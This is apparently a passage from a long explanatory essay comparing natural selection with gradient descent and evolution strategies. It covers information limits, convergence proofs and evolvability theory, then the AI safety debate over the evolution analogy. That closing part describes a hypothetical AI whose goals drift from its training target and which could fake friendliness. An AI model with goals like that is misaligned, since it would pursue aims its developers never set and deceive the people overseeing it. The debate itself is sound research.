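
G = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

β = (0.2, 0)

Body size changes by 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, and leg length by 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.1. Legs get longer even though longer legs don't help, because many of the genes that make bodies larger also make legs longer. Plain gradient descent would not have changed leg length.

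A gradient step reshaped by G can be larger or smaller than the plain one, depending on its direction. To a first approximation, the rise in average relative fitness is each trait's change times its entry in β, added up:

| Selection gradient β | Change in traits | Rise in fitness | Rise in fitness without the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
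| (0.2, −0.2) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The covariance between body size and leg length speeds up the response when selection favours larger bodies and longer legs, but halves it when selection favours larger bodies and shorter legs. If the two traits always varied together exactly, selection for larger bodies and shorter legs would produce no response, however strong it was.

Frank uses this form to describe learning algorithms in general. He writes the change in the parameters as M f + b + ξ, where f is the slope of performance, M is a table that rescales it, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. His M is the covariance of the traits themselves, not only of their heritable part. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike. Newton's method, a classical optimisation technique, uses the inverse of the curvature as M, so it takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly.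 Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, scales each weight's step using the history of its gradients.

Natural selection and gradient descent both belong to this family, but the formula doesn't show how much work it takes to find f. Backpropagation calculates f exactly for a batch of data. Selection estimates it from the offspring counts of a limited number of organisms, and this estimate is subject to all the errors of ES estimates plus some that are specific to selection.

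### The G matrix and CMA-ES

CMA-ES shapes its random changes with a covariance matrix, which would take the place of G in Lande's equation.

When a population is normally distributed, multiplying the slope of average fitness by the covariance matrix gives the natural gradient. This is the direction of fastest improvement if we measure the distance between two populations by how easily we can tell them apart statistically. Otwinowski and LaMont show that natural selection moves a population's average in this direction. *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometry perspective* (Akimoto, Nagata and colleagues, 2012) shows that the CMA-ES update is also natural gradient learning on expected fitness.

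The two differ in how the matrix changes. Selection on its own uses up variation. Under Otwinowski and LaMont's approximation, after selection of strength t,

1/new variance = 1/old variance + t × curvature

where the curvature measures how sharply fitness bends downwards around the population's average. If the variance starts at 1, t is 1 and the curvature is 3, the variance falls to 0.25. In a direction with no curvature it stays at 1. The population therefore keeps its variation in the directions where variation does little harm.

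Strong selection also moves the average almost to the optimum in one step. If the slope in the same example is 6, the optimum is 6/3 = 2 units away. Selection of strength 1 moves the average 1.5 units, and selection of strength 10 moves it 1.94. A step of Newton's method would land exactly on the optimum.

But strong selection leaves few distinct individuals, and the approximation then fails. Otwinowski and LaMont found that selection of intermediate strength gives the most information about the shape of the fitness landscape, which is fitness as a function of the traits. After selection, new variation must come from mutation and recombination, whereas CMA-ES draws a fresh set of candidates each generation and can widen its distribution in a direction that has been successful.

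A living population holds G only implicitly, in the differences among its individuals, and a population of N individuals can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. Otwinowski and LaMont copied this in an algorithm that makes each new candidate by adding up random multiples of the differences between existing candidates and their average. The new candidates have the same expected covariance as the old ones, so the algorithm never stores the d² numbers that CMA-ES needs. It performed similarly to CMA-ES, but their examples had only two or five dimensions, far fewer than neural networks have.

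### How much selection can learn per generation

The share of individuals that selection keeps limits how much information it can add to the genome in each generation, as in the genetic algorithm for Atari games. The blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports an older argument of this type. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to reproduce, selection keeps one in eight, which adds at most 3 bits per generation.

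J. B. S. Haldane reached a similarly low limit in 1957. To replace one gene variant with a better one, a population has to lose many individuals that carry the old one, and a species can survive only so many extra deaths. He estimated that a replacement takes about 300 generations on average. Motoo Kimura (1961) converted the required deaths into bits of information and estimated that higher organisms had accumulated on the order of 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024) names him as one of the first to treat selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment.

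Recombination raises the limit on how much a population can gain from selection in each generation. David MacKay analyzed a simple model of this in his 2003 textbook on information theory. A genome is a list of sites that are each right or wrong, fitness is the number of right sites, and the fitter half of the population reproduces. Without recombination, the population gains about one right site per generation. Recombination increases the gain to the order of the square root of the number of sites, so a genome of 10,000 sites can gain tens of right sites per generation.

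Selection acts on all the sites in a genome at once. Among random genomes of 10,000 sites, the number of correct sites has a standard deviation of 50. The best half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the best half of the genomes raises the average number of correct sites by about 40. Recombination then creates new combinations and restores the spread. Without recombination, copies of a few good genomes take over, and further progress has to wait for new mutations.

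Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general limit. To define genetic information, they compare how evolution would turn out if it ran many times with selection and many times without. The more the two sets of outcomes differ, the more information selection has added. If selection fixes one particular DNA letter at each of n sites, it has added 2n bits, since there are four letters. The limit is

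information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, the average of w log₂ w over the population. It is zero if all individuals are equally fit and 1 bit if the better half leaves all the offspring.

Kimura's limit was roughly C, so the new one is larger by a factor of about N. Producing a new generation takes kN choices of a parent, and each choice can add up to C bits, but these bits add up only if the choices provide different information. If only one individual out of 100 has a useful variant and only that individual reproduces, C is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The total gain is also just 6.6 bits, because all 100 choices select the same variant. Weak selection on many genes comes much closer to the limit. According to Hledík and colleagues, the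 earlier limits were so strict because they came from models without chance, which don't cover this case.

Hledík and colleagues also give an example for humans, in which an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and a cost of 0.03 bits give a limit of 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify 10% of the human genome, or 600 million bits, in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and selection may also have changed direction and undone earlier progress.

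Selection also has to preserve information against mutation. Haldane and others estimated that it could maintain only about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites and found that only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation maintained 88 bits. Each site held less than a tenth of a bit, which means having the better variant about 67% of the time instead of 50%. Without recombination, the same amount of selection maintained less information.

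The same effect applies to the blog post's limit. Its author added a note that a simulation of a sexual population didn't match the post's result. In a second version of the simulation, written by Wei Dai, the amount of information that selection could support grew with 1/μ². Hledík and colleagues report that Watkins derived the same dependence on μ for large populations under weak selection.

### Bits per generation and the size of a gradient

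In the digit classifier of Zhang and colleagues, the gradient has 3,274,634 entries, or about 105 million bits at 32 bits each, and gradient descent computes a new one at every update. This figure may not be directly comparable with the 600 bits per generation.

A gradient can take up much more storage space than the information it contains requires. It depends only on the current weights and the batch of training data, so given the weights, it can't contain more information than the batch. A batch of 50 images of handwritten digits has 784 pixels per image at 8 bits each, plus 50 labels, or about 314,000 bits. Most of those bits describe details of the handwriting that don't affect which digit it is. The labels alone contain only about 166 bits. Gradient entries for directions that don't affect the network's output add nothing useful either.

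Genetic information, as Hledík and colleagues define it, measures how far selection has changed the likely outcomes of evolution, whereas the size of a gradient describes one instruction for changing the weights. In the example of 10,000 sites, selection adds 40 right sites in one generation, but each site's chance of being right rises only from 50% to 50.4%, which adds only about half a bit to a randomly chosen genome. The fair comparison is the improvement each method achieves for a given amount of data or computation, as in the earlier experiments.

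### How blind is mutation?

Mutation counts as blind in Donald Campbell's strict sense only if it does not favour helpful changes.

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published a classic test of whether bacteria become resistant to a virus through chance mutations or because of exposure to it. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed them to a virus that kills bacteria. If exposure had caused resistance, all the cultures should have had similar numbers of resistant bacteria. Instead, most had few or none and some had very many. This fits chance mutations that happened before exposure, since an early mutation leaves many resistant descendants.

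Mutation is biased in other ways. Changes between the DNA letters A and G, or between C and T, are usually more common than other changes, although twice as many other changes are possible. The rate also varies along the genome. In 2022 Monroe and colleagues reported that in thale cress, a small plant, mutations were about half as frequent inside genes as outside them, and rarer still in essential genes. Other geneticists replied that errors in identifying the mutations could explain the pattern. Even if the pattern is real, it would only protect important genes from change in general. Safe mutation, the Uber team's method, likewise reduces changes to sensitive weights without making a useful change more likely than its opposite.

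Recombination is less blind than mutation because it combines variants that have already survived selection. Otwinowski and LaMont describe a population spread along a narrow ridge of high fitness. A random mutation will probably push an individual off the ridge, and the expected damage grows with the number of harmful directions. Recombined offspring tend to vary in the same directions as their parents, so they are more likely to stay on the ridge. This works only if the effects of genes roughly add up. Otherwise, an offspring can inherit half of one good combination and half of another, and the two halves may not work together.

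Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution can also change how genes affect the body, and so which variations mutation produces, much as training changes the connections in a neural network. For example, if selection has long favoured animals with legs of equal length, it can favour a genetic system that controls all the legs together. A later mutation then lengthens or shortens all of them at once, instead of making one leg longer than the rest. Mutation is still random, but more of the variations it produces are useful.

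Past selection can shape a population's genetic system so that useful kinds of mutation arise more often, but this helps only if new problems resemble old ones. Mutations still don't follow the direction of the current error as a gradient step does. For example, a mutation is no more likely to lengthen an animal's legs when the animal needs longer legs.

It is also unclear how strongly selection can favour genes merely because they improve future variation. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (2012) considers a gene that increases recombination. The gene benefits only while it stays together with the good combinations it helped create, and recombination tends to separate them. This suggests that its advantage should be very small, but recombination has increased significantly in populations under artificial selection, and simulations of adaptation at many sites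 show that selection for more recombination can be strong.

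## Proofs that selection can imitate gradient descent, and where they stop

The Price equation links selection to ES when many individuals leave offspring in proportion to their scores. A single lineage, in which each mutant either replaces its parent or disappears, gets much less information from each trial, but on average it still follows the gradient if its mutations are small enough.

### One lineage and very small mutations

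Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple rule. Add an independent random number, with a standard deviation of σ, to every weight. If this changes the loss by ΔU, keep the mutant with probability

min(1, e^(−βΔU))

and otherwise go back to the parent. The rule always keeps an improvement, and β sets how strict it is with harmful mutations. With an infinite β it rejects every mutant that is worse than its parent. It is then the search with one parent and one offspring from the first section, without the adjustment of the mutation size.

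To see why this follows the gradient, we can split each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For a tiny mutation, only the part along the gradient changes the loss, so that part alone decides whether the mutant survives. The sideways part is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, among survivors as among all mutants, so it averages out to zero. With an infinite β, the rule discards the uphill half of the mutations. The average movement per trial, counting a rejected mutant as no movement, is then

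σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

straight downhill. This is gradient descent with the gradient rescaled to a fixed length, because the average step is the same on steep and gentle slopes. With a finite β, the average step is βσ²/2 times the gradient, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

A single run is much noisier than this average because it keeps the sideways part of every mutation it accepts. In a network with 7,489 weights, an accepted mutation has a length of about 87σ, of which about 0.8σ points downhill. After n trials, the downhill movement adds up to about 0.4σn. The sideways movement adds up to about σ√(nd/2), where d is the number of weights, because its direction is random. If the gradient stays constant, the two distances are equal after about πd trials, or 23,500 for this network.

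If β is infinite, smaller mutations reduce the noise. A run with mutations a hundred times smaller needs a hundred times as many trials to travel the same distance downhill, but drifts only a tenth as far sideways. If β is finite, the sideways drift over that distance stays the same however small the mutations are, so only the average of many runs approaches gradient descent.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the proof on networks small enough to train both ways. A network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave from 1,000 points. Gradient descent took a million tiny steps, and each run of mutation and selection, with an infinite β, took 10 million trials. The weights in single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs lay close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the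 average of 100 runs was almost the same network that gradient descent produced. When they made the mutations 1,000 times larger, with β set to 1,000, single runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still roughly matched it.

The proof holds only when the loss depends on the weights alone. If each trial uses new training examples or a new game, a worse mutant can survive through a lucky score. The proof also shows only that selection and gradient descent follow matching paths, not that they need the same amount of computation. Gradient descent reached the same result with a tenth as many, larger steps, so it needed at most 100,000 steps, while one run of selection used 10 million trials.

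### From one lineage to a population

The same argument covers a living population if a mutation's chance of spreading to everyone rises with its advantage, and if six further conditions hold:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers whose length never changes.
- A mutation is as likely in one direction as in any other.
- Mutations are extremely small.
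- Each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears.
- There is no recombination.

The last two conditions are unnecessary if genes eventually mix through the whole population. Many mutations can then spread at the same time, and each one succeeds or fails according to its own effect.

No real population meets all these conditions. DNA consists of separate letters, so fitness can differ between neighbouring genomes but has no true gradient. Some mutations are more common than others, which shifts the average step away from the direction of the gradient, much as the covariance between traits does in Lande's equation. Fitness also depends on other organisms, and in that respect evolution is closer to a game-playing program that trains against copies of itself than to a network that learns from a fixed set of images.

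Even when the conditions hold, selection matches gradient descent only in its average direction, not in its noise. Suppose that two weights have the same gradient entry on every training example, +1 for half of the examples and −1 for the other half. Both entries average zero over the whole dataset, but gradient descent on mini-batches still moves the two weights, always together. Selection on the full dataset moves them independently, because neither affects survival. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, also claims a limit equivalence, but it starts from the observation that mini-batch noise helps gradient descent find solutions that work for the whole dataset. If it does, the type of noise matters. However, selection could also produce correlated noise if the environment varies, for example if a dry year favours two traits together.

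It is also unsurprising that the average direction is the gradient. If a method only compares scores close to its current position and treats all directions alike, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so its average step must lie along the gradient, however slow the method is.

The condition that genes mix through the whole population rules out splitting into species, which real populations do. Suppose a population sits on a pass between two fitness peaks. Some lineages climb one peak and some the other, and if they stop interbreeding they become separate species. The average genome stays on the pass, where no individuals remain. Gradient descent from a nearby point would have climbed one of the peaks, so a splitting population is more like many gradient descent runs from slightly different starting points than like a single run. Whitelam and colleagues' average similarly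 follows the gradient only while the separate runs stay close together, as they did in these tests with small mutations.

Frank connects single networks to populations in another way, through the Price equation. As a population shrinks towards a single point, the statistical slopes in his formula become ordinary gradients, so the formula also covers one network's weights. Newton's method gets its information from derivatives at one point, natural selection from many individuals at different points, and Adam from the points it has already visited. Frank needs only the slope, the rescaling matrix, the bias and the noise to work out how the average changes. But if a population is divided between two peaks, its average does not describe any actual individual.

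### The same direction at a different speed

For a simple objective, a bowl that is equally steep in all directions, we know exactly how much slower a lineage is than gradient descent. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) credits Ingo Rechenberg with the search that uses one parent and one offspring, which he published in 1973.

Let ρ be the remaining distance to the bottom of the bowl, and let s = σd/ρ be the size of the mutations relative to that distance. A mutation moves the network towards the bottom by σz, where z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its sideways part takes the network further away. If d is large, the mutation shortens the distance by a fraction of about

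(sz − s²/2) / d

The offspring is better than its parent only if z is larger than s/2. Large mutations therefore rarely succeed, and small ones gain little when they do. Averaging over z, with failures counting as zero, gives:

| Relative mutation size s | Offspring that improve | Average progress per trial | Trials to get ten times closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.143/d | 16.1d |
| 1.22 | 27% | 0.2025/d | 11.4d |
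| 1.68 | 20% | 0.188/d | 12.3d |
| 3 | 7% | 0.088/d | 26.2d |

The second row is the best possible, and *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) gives the same maximum of 0.2025. Getting ten times closer takes ln 10 / 0.2025, or 11.4, trials per weight, which is about 37 million trials for a network the size of the digit classifier (3,274,634 weights). Gradient descent can reach the bottom of this bowl in one step because the gradient lies along the line to the bottom. That step takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

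The search keeps up this rate only if its mutations shrink as it gets closer to the optimum, which is why the algorithm adjusts their size by the success rate. According to *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013), the usual target of one success in five is a compromise between the best success rate on the bowl, 27%, and the best rate on another test function, a corridor. On the bowl, this target reduces progress by only about 7%. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) reports that earlier studies suggest the remaining distance also shrinks by a roughly constant factor per trial on a broad class of functions.

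For very small mutations, the formula gives progress of 0.4σ per trial, as in Whitelam and colleagues' proof. At the mutation size that gives the fastest progress, the sideways part cancels half of the downhill gain. The search therefore imitates gradient descent most closely when mutations are much smaller than this.

Better mutations couldn't close much of the gap, because Rechenberg's search is already within a factor of 3.5 of the limit for any method that learns only from whether each mutant is accepted or rejected. Getting ten times closer to the minimum means knowing each weight to one more decimal digit, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per weight. Each trial provides at most one bit, so without advance knowledge of where the minimum is, such a method needs at least about 3.3d trials for d weights, or 11 million for the digit classifier.

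Real losses curve more in some directions than in others. If only k directions affect the loss, k replaces d in these formulas, which can greatly reduce the number of trials. If some directions are much steeper than others, the search slows down because the steep ones require small mutations.

### What selection can learn at all

In learning theory, a slowdown proportional to d counts as minor, because the main distinction is between problems where the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n or n³, and problems where it grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ.

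The computer scientist Leslie Valiant devised a model of evolution to ask which problems evolution could solve. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives an overview of the model. An ideal function specifies the best response, +1 or −1, to every situation an organism might meet. The organism's genome encodes the function it actually follows, and mutation produces variants of that function. Performance is the correlation between the organism's responses and the ideal ones, which is 1 for a perfect organism and 0 for one that is right half the time. Selection depends only on performance, measured on a limited number of situations. A class of functions is evolvable if a population of feasible size can get close to any function in the class within a feasible number of generations.

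Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can learn from correlational statistical queries. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) defines a statistical query as a request for the average of some function of the input and its label over all inputs. The learner receives this average to within a fixed tolerance and never sees individual examples. A correlational query returns only the correlation between the labels and a chosen function of the input.

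One half of Feldman's proof is easy, because a mutant's performance is itself a correlation with the ideal function. For the other half, he designed mutation procedures that carry out the queries. They add a little of the queried function to a variant's responses, and the variant's success then shows whether that function correlates with the ideal one. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to environments where the ideal function slowly changes.

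*Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) lists several classes that can evolve if the situations always come from the same distribution. They include rules that require all of several conditions to hold, rules that require at least one, and weighted sums with a cut-off, which are much like single units of a neural network.

### The parity problem

Parity is the standard example of something that selection can't learn in this model. The input is a list of n bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. The learner has to find the set.

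Two different sets of positions give the same label on exactly half of all inputs, even if they differ in only one position. An organism that has 49 of 50 positions right therefore performs no better than one that has none right, so selection has no gradual improvements to favour. Combining several guesses in one function hardly helps, because the squares of any function's correlations with all the possible parities add up to at most 1. A function can therefore have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 parities. For 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so a learner may need about 10²⁶ queries if each has a tolerance of 0.01. The difficulty depends on the size of the set. If the learner knows that the set has two positions, there are only 4,950 candidates, and a population can try them all.

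A learner that sees individual examples can solve the problem easily. Suppose there are three bits. The input 010 has an even label, so position 2 is not in the set. The input 110 has an odd label, so position 1 is in the set. The input 001 has an odd label, so position 3 is too. For 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough, and a computer can solve the resulting equations in a fraction of a second.

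Gradient descent can fail on parity for the same reason as selection. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient entry for a weight is the average of

(output − label) × (rate at which the output changes with the weight)

Only the part of the gradient that contains the label depends on the hidden set, and that part is a correlation between the labels and a function of the input. With a very large batch, each step of gradient descent therefore gives the learner answers to d correlational queries. For a large hidden parity, almost all of these correlations are close to zero, and rounding errors can hide them.

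### How small batches get round the limit

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when gradient descent can do better than this. Let b be the number of examples in a mini-batch and ρ the precision of the gradient, meaning the step size to which the computer rounds each entry, where entries range from −1 to 1. They proved that if bρ is less than 1/8, gradient descent can simulate any learner that works from examples, including the equation solver for parity, and that the simulation is efficient if the learner is. If bρ² is large compared with the logarithm of the problem's size, gradient descent can learn nothing that statistical queries can't. The theorems don't settle the cases between these two conditions.

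Averages over a small batch can reveal single examples. The average answer to a yes-or-no question over 50 examples is a multiple of 1/50, so a learner with a small enough rounding error can recover the exact number of yeses. It can first count the examples in a batch that begin with a 1, then apply narrower conditions to later batches until exactly one example in a batch fits. The gradient then contains every bit of that example, and the update stores them in the weights. Once the weights hold enough examples, other parts of the network can run the learning algorithm on them.

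Many practical training runs meet the numerical condition. For a batch of 50, ρ has to be below 1/400. The 32-bit numbers common in scientific computing have 24 significant bits, which would roughly allow batches of up to two million examples. A common 16-bit format has only eight significant bits, which would allow about 32. (These figures are approximate because computers round relative to the size of a number, not on a fixed scale.)

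The condition on the network is much harder to meet. Abbe and colleagues designed their network for the proof and gave it an unusual activation function made of five straight pieces. Its connections already contain the learning algorithm it will simulate, and it can solve parity only because they built an equation solver into it. An ordinary network with random starting weights has no such solver, so the theorem is no reason to expect that training one would solve a large hidden parity.

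Feldman's proof likewise shows only that a population can evolve everything learnable from correlational queries, not that this is likely. It relies on mutation procedures designed for the purpose, and nothing suggests that living cells have them. But the result that parity can't evolve in Valiant's model holds for every feasible mutation procedure, as long as selection depends on average performance.

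These theorems distinguish learning from averages from learning from individual examples, so they don't separate gradients from selection. If ES gives every copy the same small batch and computes the scores precisely, it can recover that batch's gradient in d + 1 runs by changing one weight at a time. ES could therefore also train Abbe and colleagues' special network, though with far more computation. An animal's number of offspring, in contrast, is much more like the answer to a query with a wide tolerance.

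## Is training different in kind from natural selection?

Selection and gradient descent can follow the same path on average, but they may still produce different kinds of results. This question matters most in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, where researchers disagree about whether natural selection is a good guide to what AI training will produce.

### The evolution analogy

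Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Part of their argument is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and biologists call this measure of success inclusive genetic fitness. It produced people who want sweet food, sex and friends, because those wants used to lead to more surviving descendants, but whose main goal is not to spread their genes. People later invented contraception and could have sex without having children.

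Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. A system trained to be kind may end up wanting things that merely accompanied kindness during training. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, they predict that such a system would eventually invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to genetic fitness.

The supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* describes gradient descent and natural selection as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", but doesn't claim that the two processes are the same. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles, because developers push a network towards the behaviour they want without knowing which internal structures produce it. On this argument,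 training for a behaviour doesn't determine the goals behind it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent gets far more information than natural selection. Gradient descent calculates a gradient for every weight with each new batch of text, while the results of selection had to fit into the genome. But they think this difference makes the outcome worse. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and a small genome has no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that built people who really cared about their friends were a simpler solution. A network trained by gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need of that solution and could produce friendly behaviour in many other ways.

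### Do the differences affect the lesson?

Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* sets out both sides through two invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but he thinks his argument holds however a search finds its improvements. He argues that human evolution is the only case in which an outer search has produced a general intelligence, and that the resulting minds didn't share the goal of the search.

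Simplicia answers that natural selection gave very little guidance. It favoured only leaving more descendants, and many different sets of wants could have led to that. Developers can specify the right output for billions of inputs, which leaves far less room for surprises. She adds that selective breeding mostly works, as it has given us loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Doomimir replies with cases where it went wrong. When experimenters bred insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

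Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a similar objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. People's love of ice cream is a standard example of a want that selection did not directly favour. But our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection could not act against a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise an AI as soon as they see it do something they don't want.

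This advantage is real, but it covers only the behaviour that developers see. A capable AI will eventually meet situations that its training didn't include, just as humans met ice cream after their tastes had evolved. Dense supervision doesn't remove this problem, because a network can fit all its training data and still fail on new data. Ordinary training rarely produces such a network, though, which supports Simplicia's position.

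The evolution analogy is strong evidence that a search can produce a mind whose goals differ from what the search optimized for. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because it is a single case. To estimate the frequency, we need to know how the search works and what guidance it gets, so the differences between training and natural selection matter for that question.

Other critics dispute that the single case was a failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that human intelligence was a huge success by natural selection's measure, because there are now billions of humans. It adds that if intelligent species usually lost touch with fitness and died out, we should expect to find traces of their ruined cities. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the trend is what matters. Whenever people have found a way to get more of what they like at the expense of reproduction, they have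 taken it, and future technology may let them do without DNA altogether. The critics are right about the record so far, while the reply is a prediction about technology that doesn't exist yet.

*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* questions what humans were selected for. As the environment changed, so did the traits that selection favoured, whereas developers can keep selecting for the same property. On this reading, the analogy with evolution suggests that AIs should be quite likely to do what developers selected them for.

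*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the analogy with evolution has become unnecessary because we now have direct evidence of how trained AIs behave on new inputs. Similarly, if we had reports from a particular war, we wouldn't estimate its casualties from the average of all wars. This is a good reason to prefer experiments for questions about existing systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly worried about systems more capable than any that researchers have tested, and experimental results also have to be extrapolated to those systems.

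### Which process corresponds to evolution?

Humans learn through two processes: natural selection shaped the genome over millions of years, and each brain learns over a lifetime. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* (2023), a published conversation, the blogger Scott Alexander realised that he had been mixing up the two. He concluded that in AI both happen in the same step and by the same algorithm.

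Several commenters on the same conversation disagreed with that conclusion. They argued that evolution corresponds to AI research, in which people design network architectures and training methods, and that a training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning. One commenter cited a fuller version of this argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that evolution mainly produced a learning algorithm, along with a reward system that determines what feels good or bad.

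In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman compares training to evolution and in-context learning to learning. In-context learning is when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

| View | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training | None that is separate from training |
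| Byrnes | Design of architectures and training methods | Training |
| Buckman | Training | In-context learning |

The answer affects what human evolution can tell us about AI. If Byrnes is right, a person learns to love ice cream much as a network learns behaviour that earns a reward. The genome supplied a reward for sugar and fat, the person ate ice cream, and the brain learned to like it. On this view, the mistake was in the reward, not in a search that missed its target, and AI developers write the reward themselves. They can still write a bad one, and a network can still learn something other than what the reward was meant to teach, but neither problem depends on a comparison with evolution.

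The disagreement is partly about how much the genome specifies. Yudkowsky estimates that it contains about 7.5 megabytes of instructions for wiring the brain. He starts from 750 megabytes for the whole genome, assumes that 90% is junk, and counts a tenth of the rest as wiring instructions. He believes that these include instructions for specific abilities, such as detecting cheats. One commenter on the conversation expects them to contain mostly what AI researchers put in their code, such as learning rules, the network layout and the reward function, as well as instructions for running the body.

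In a small experiment described in those comments, the commenter gave the Wason selection task to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time. In this task, people see four cards and must decide which ones to turn over to check a rule. They do badly when the rule is about numbers and colours, but much better when it is about under-age drinking, which some psychologists explain by an inborn ability to detect cheats. The model failed all ten attempts at the ordinary version but succeeded in nine out of ten when the rule was about keeping hands off a hot stove.

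The model had no genome, so a reasoner can get this pattern from learning alone. The test was very small, though, and the model learned from text by people who show the same pattern, so it may have copied them.

None of the three mappings fits exactly. Pretraining starts from random weights, while a newborn foal can stand and walk within hours, so pretraining has to provide some of the abilities that evolution gave the foal. But it also teaches a model languages and facts that no genome contains. Byrnes's version fits better on the point that matters most for control, since a training run, like learning within a lifetime, directly changes the network that does the thinking.

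"Different in kind" can refer to how much information a search gets from each trial, what it changes, whether it has foresight, or who sets its objective.

### Information per trial

Selection provides one number for each organism's life, while backpropagation computes one for every weight. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection encodes a handful of bits per generation, and conclude that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than selection encodes in a thousand generations. Newer theory allows hundreds of bits per generation for a species like ours, but this doesn't change their conclusion.

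Natural selection also changes genomes more slowly than training changes weights. In a population of 10,000 people, a new gene variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring takes about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years, to spread to nearly everyone, if it survives the first few generations. A network can complete a weight update in seconds. Its weights can also change by any small amount, while a DNA letter can only be swapped for another.

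Training and natural selection also combine improvements differently. If two people carry different useful mutations, no one has both until they or their descendants have children together. Training averages the gradients from a batch of, say, a thousand examples into one update to one network.

These differences are very large, but they are differences of degree. Evolution strategies fall between the two, since adding more copies brings their update as close to the gradient as we like. For fine-tuning, 30 copies were enough to match a gradient-based method. If learning more per trial made a process different in kind, evolution strategies would have to change in kind somewhere between 30 copies and infinitely many.

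### What the search alters

Natural selection changes a genome, which then directs the growth of a brain. By Yudkowsky's figures, the genome has 7.5 megabytes of instructions for wiring 100 trillion connections, or one bit for every 1.7 million. Selection therefore can't set each connection and can only change the rules by which connections grow and learn. Gradient descent changes every weight directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times the size of the whole human genome.

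The clearest difference between natural selection and AI training is that natural selection searches over a compact set of instructions for building a network, while AI training searches over the network itself. This difference has little to do with gradients. The genetic algorithm that learned to play Atari games used no gradient, but like gradient descent, it changed all four million weights directly.

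Pope, a critic of the analogy, argues that direct access to the weights lets developers correct unwanted behaviour where it arises, while evolution had to work through the genome. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend the analogy, argue that the small genome forced selection towards simple solutions such as real friendship, and that gradient descent is under less pressure to find them. Both arguments have some truth, but neither side has measured how strong these effects are. The guessing experiments showed that networks have their own bias towards simple functions, so having many weights doesn't remove the pressure for simplicity. Direct access to the weights also doesn't let developers change each behaviour separately. When researchers fine-tuned a language model on one task with a gradient-based method, its behaviour on other tasks changed too, by about a quarter as much.

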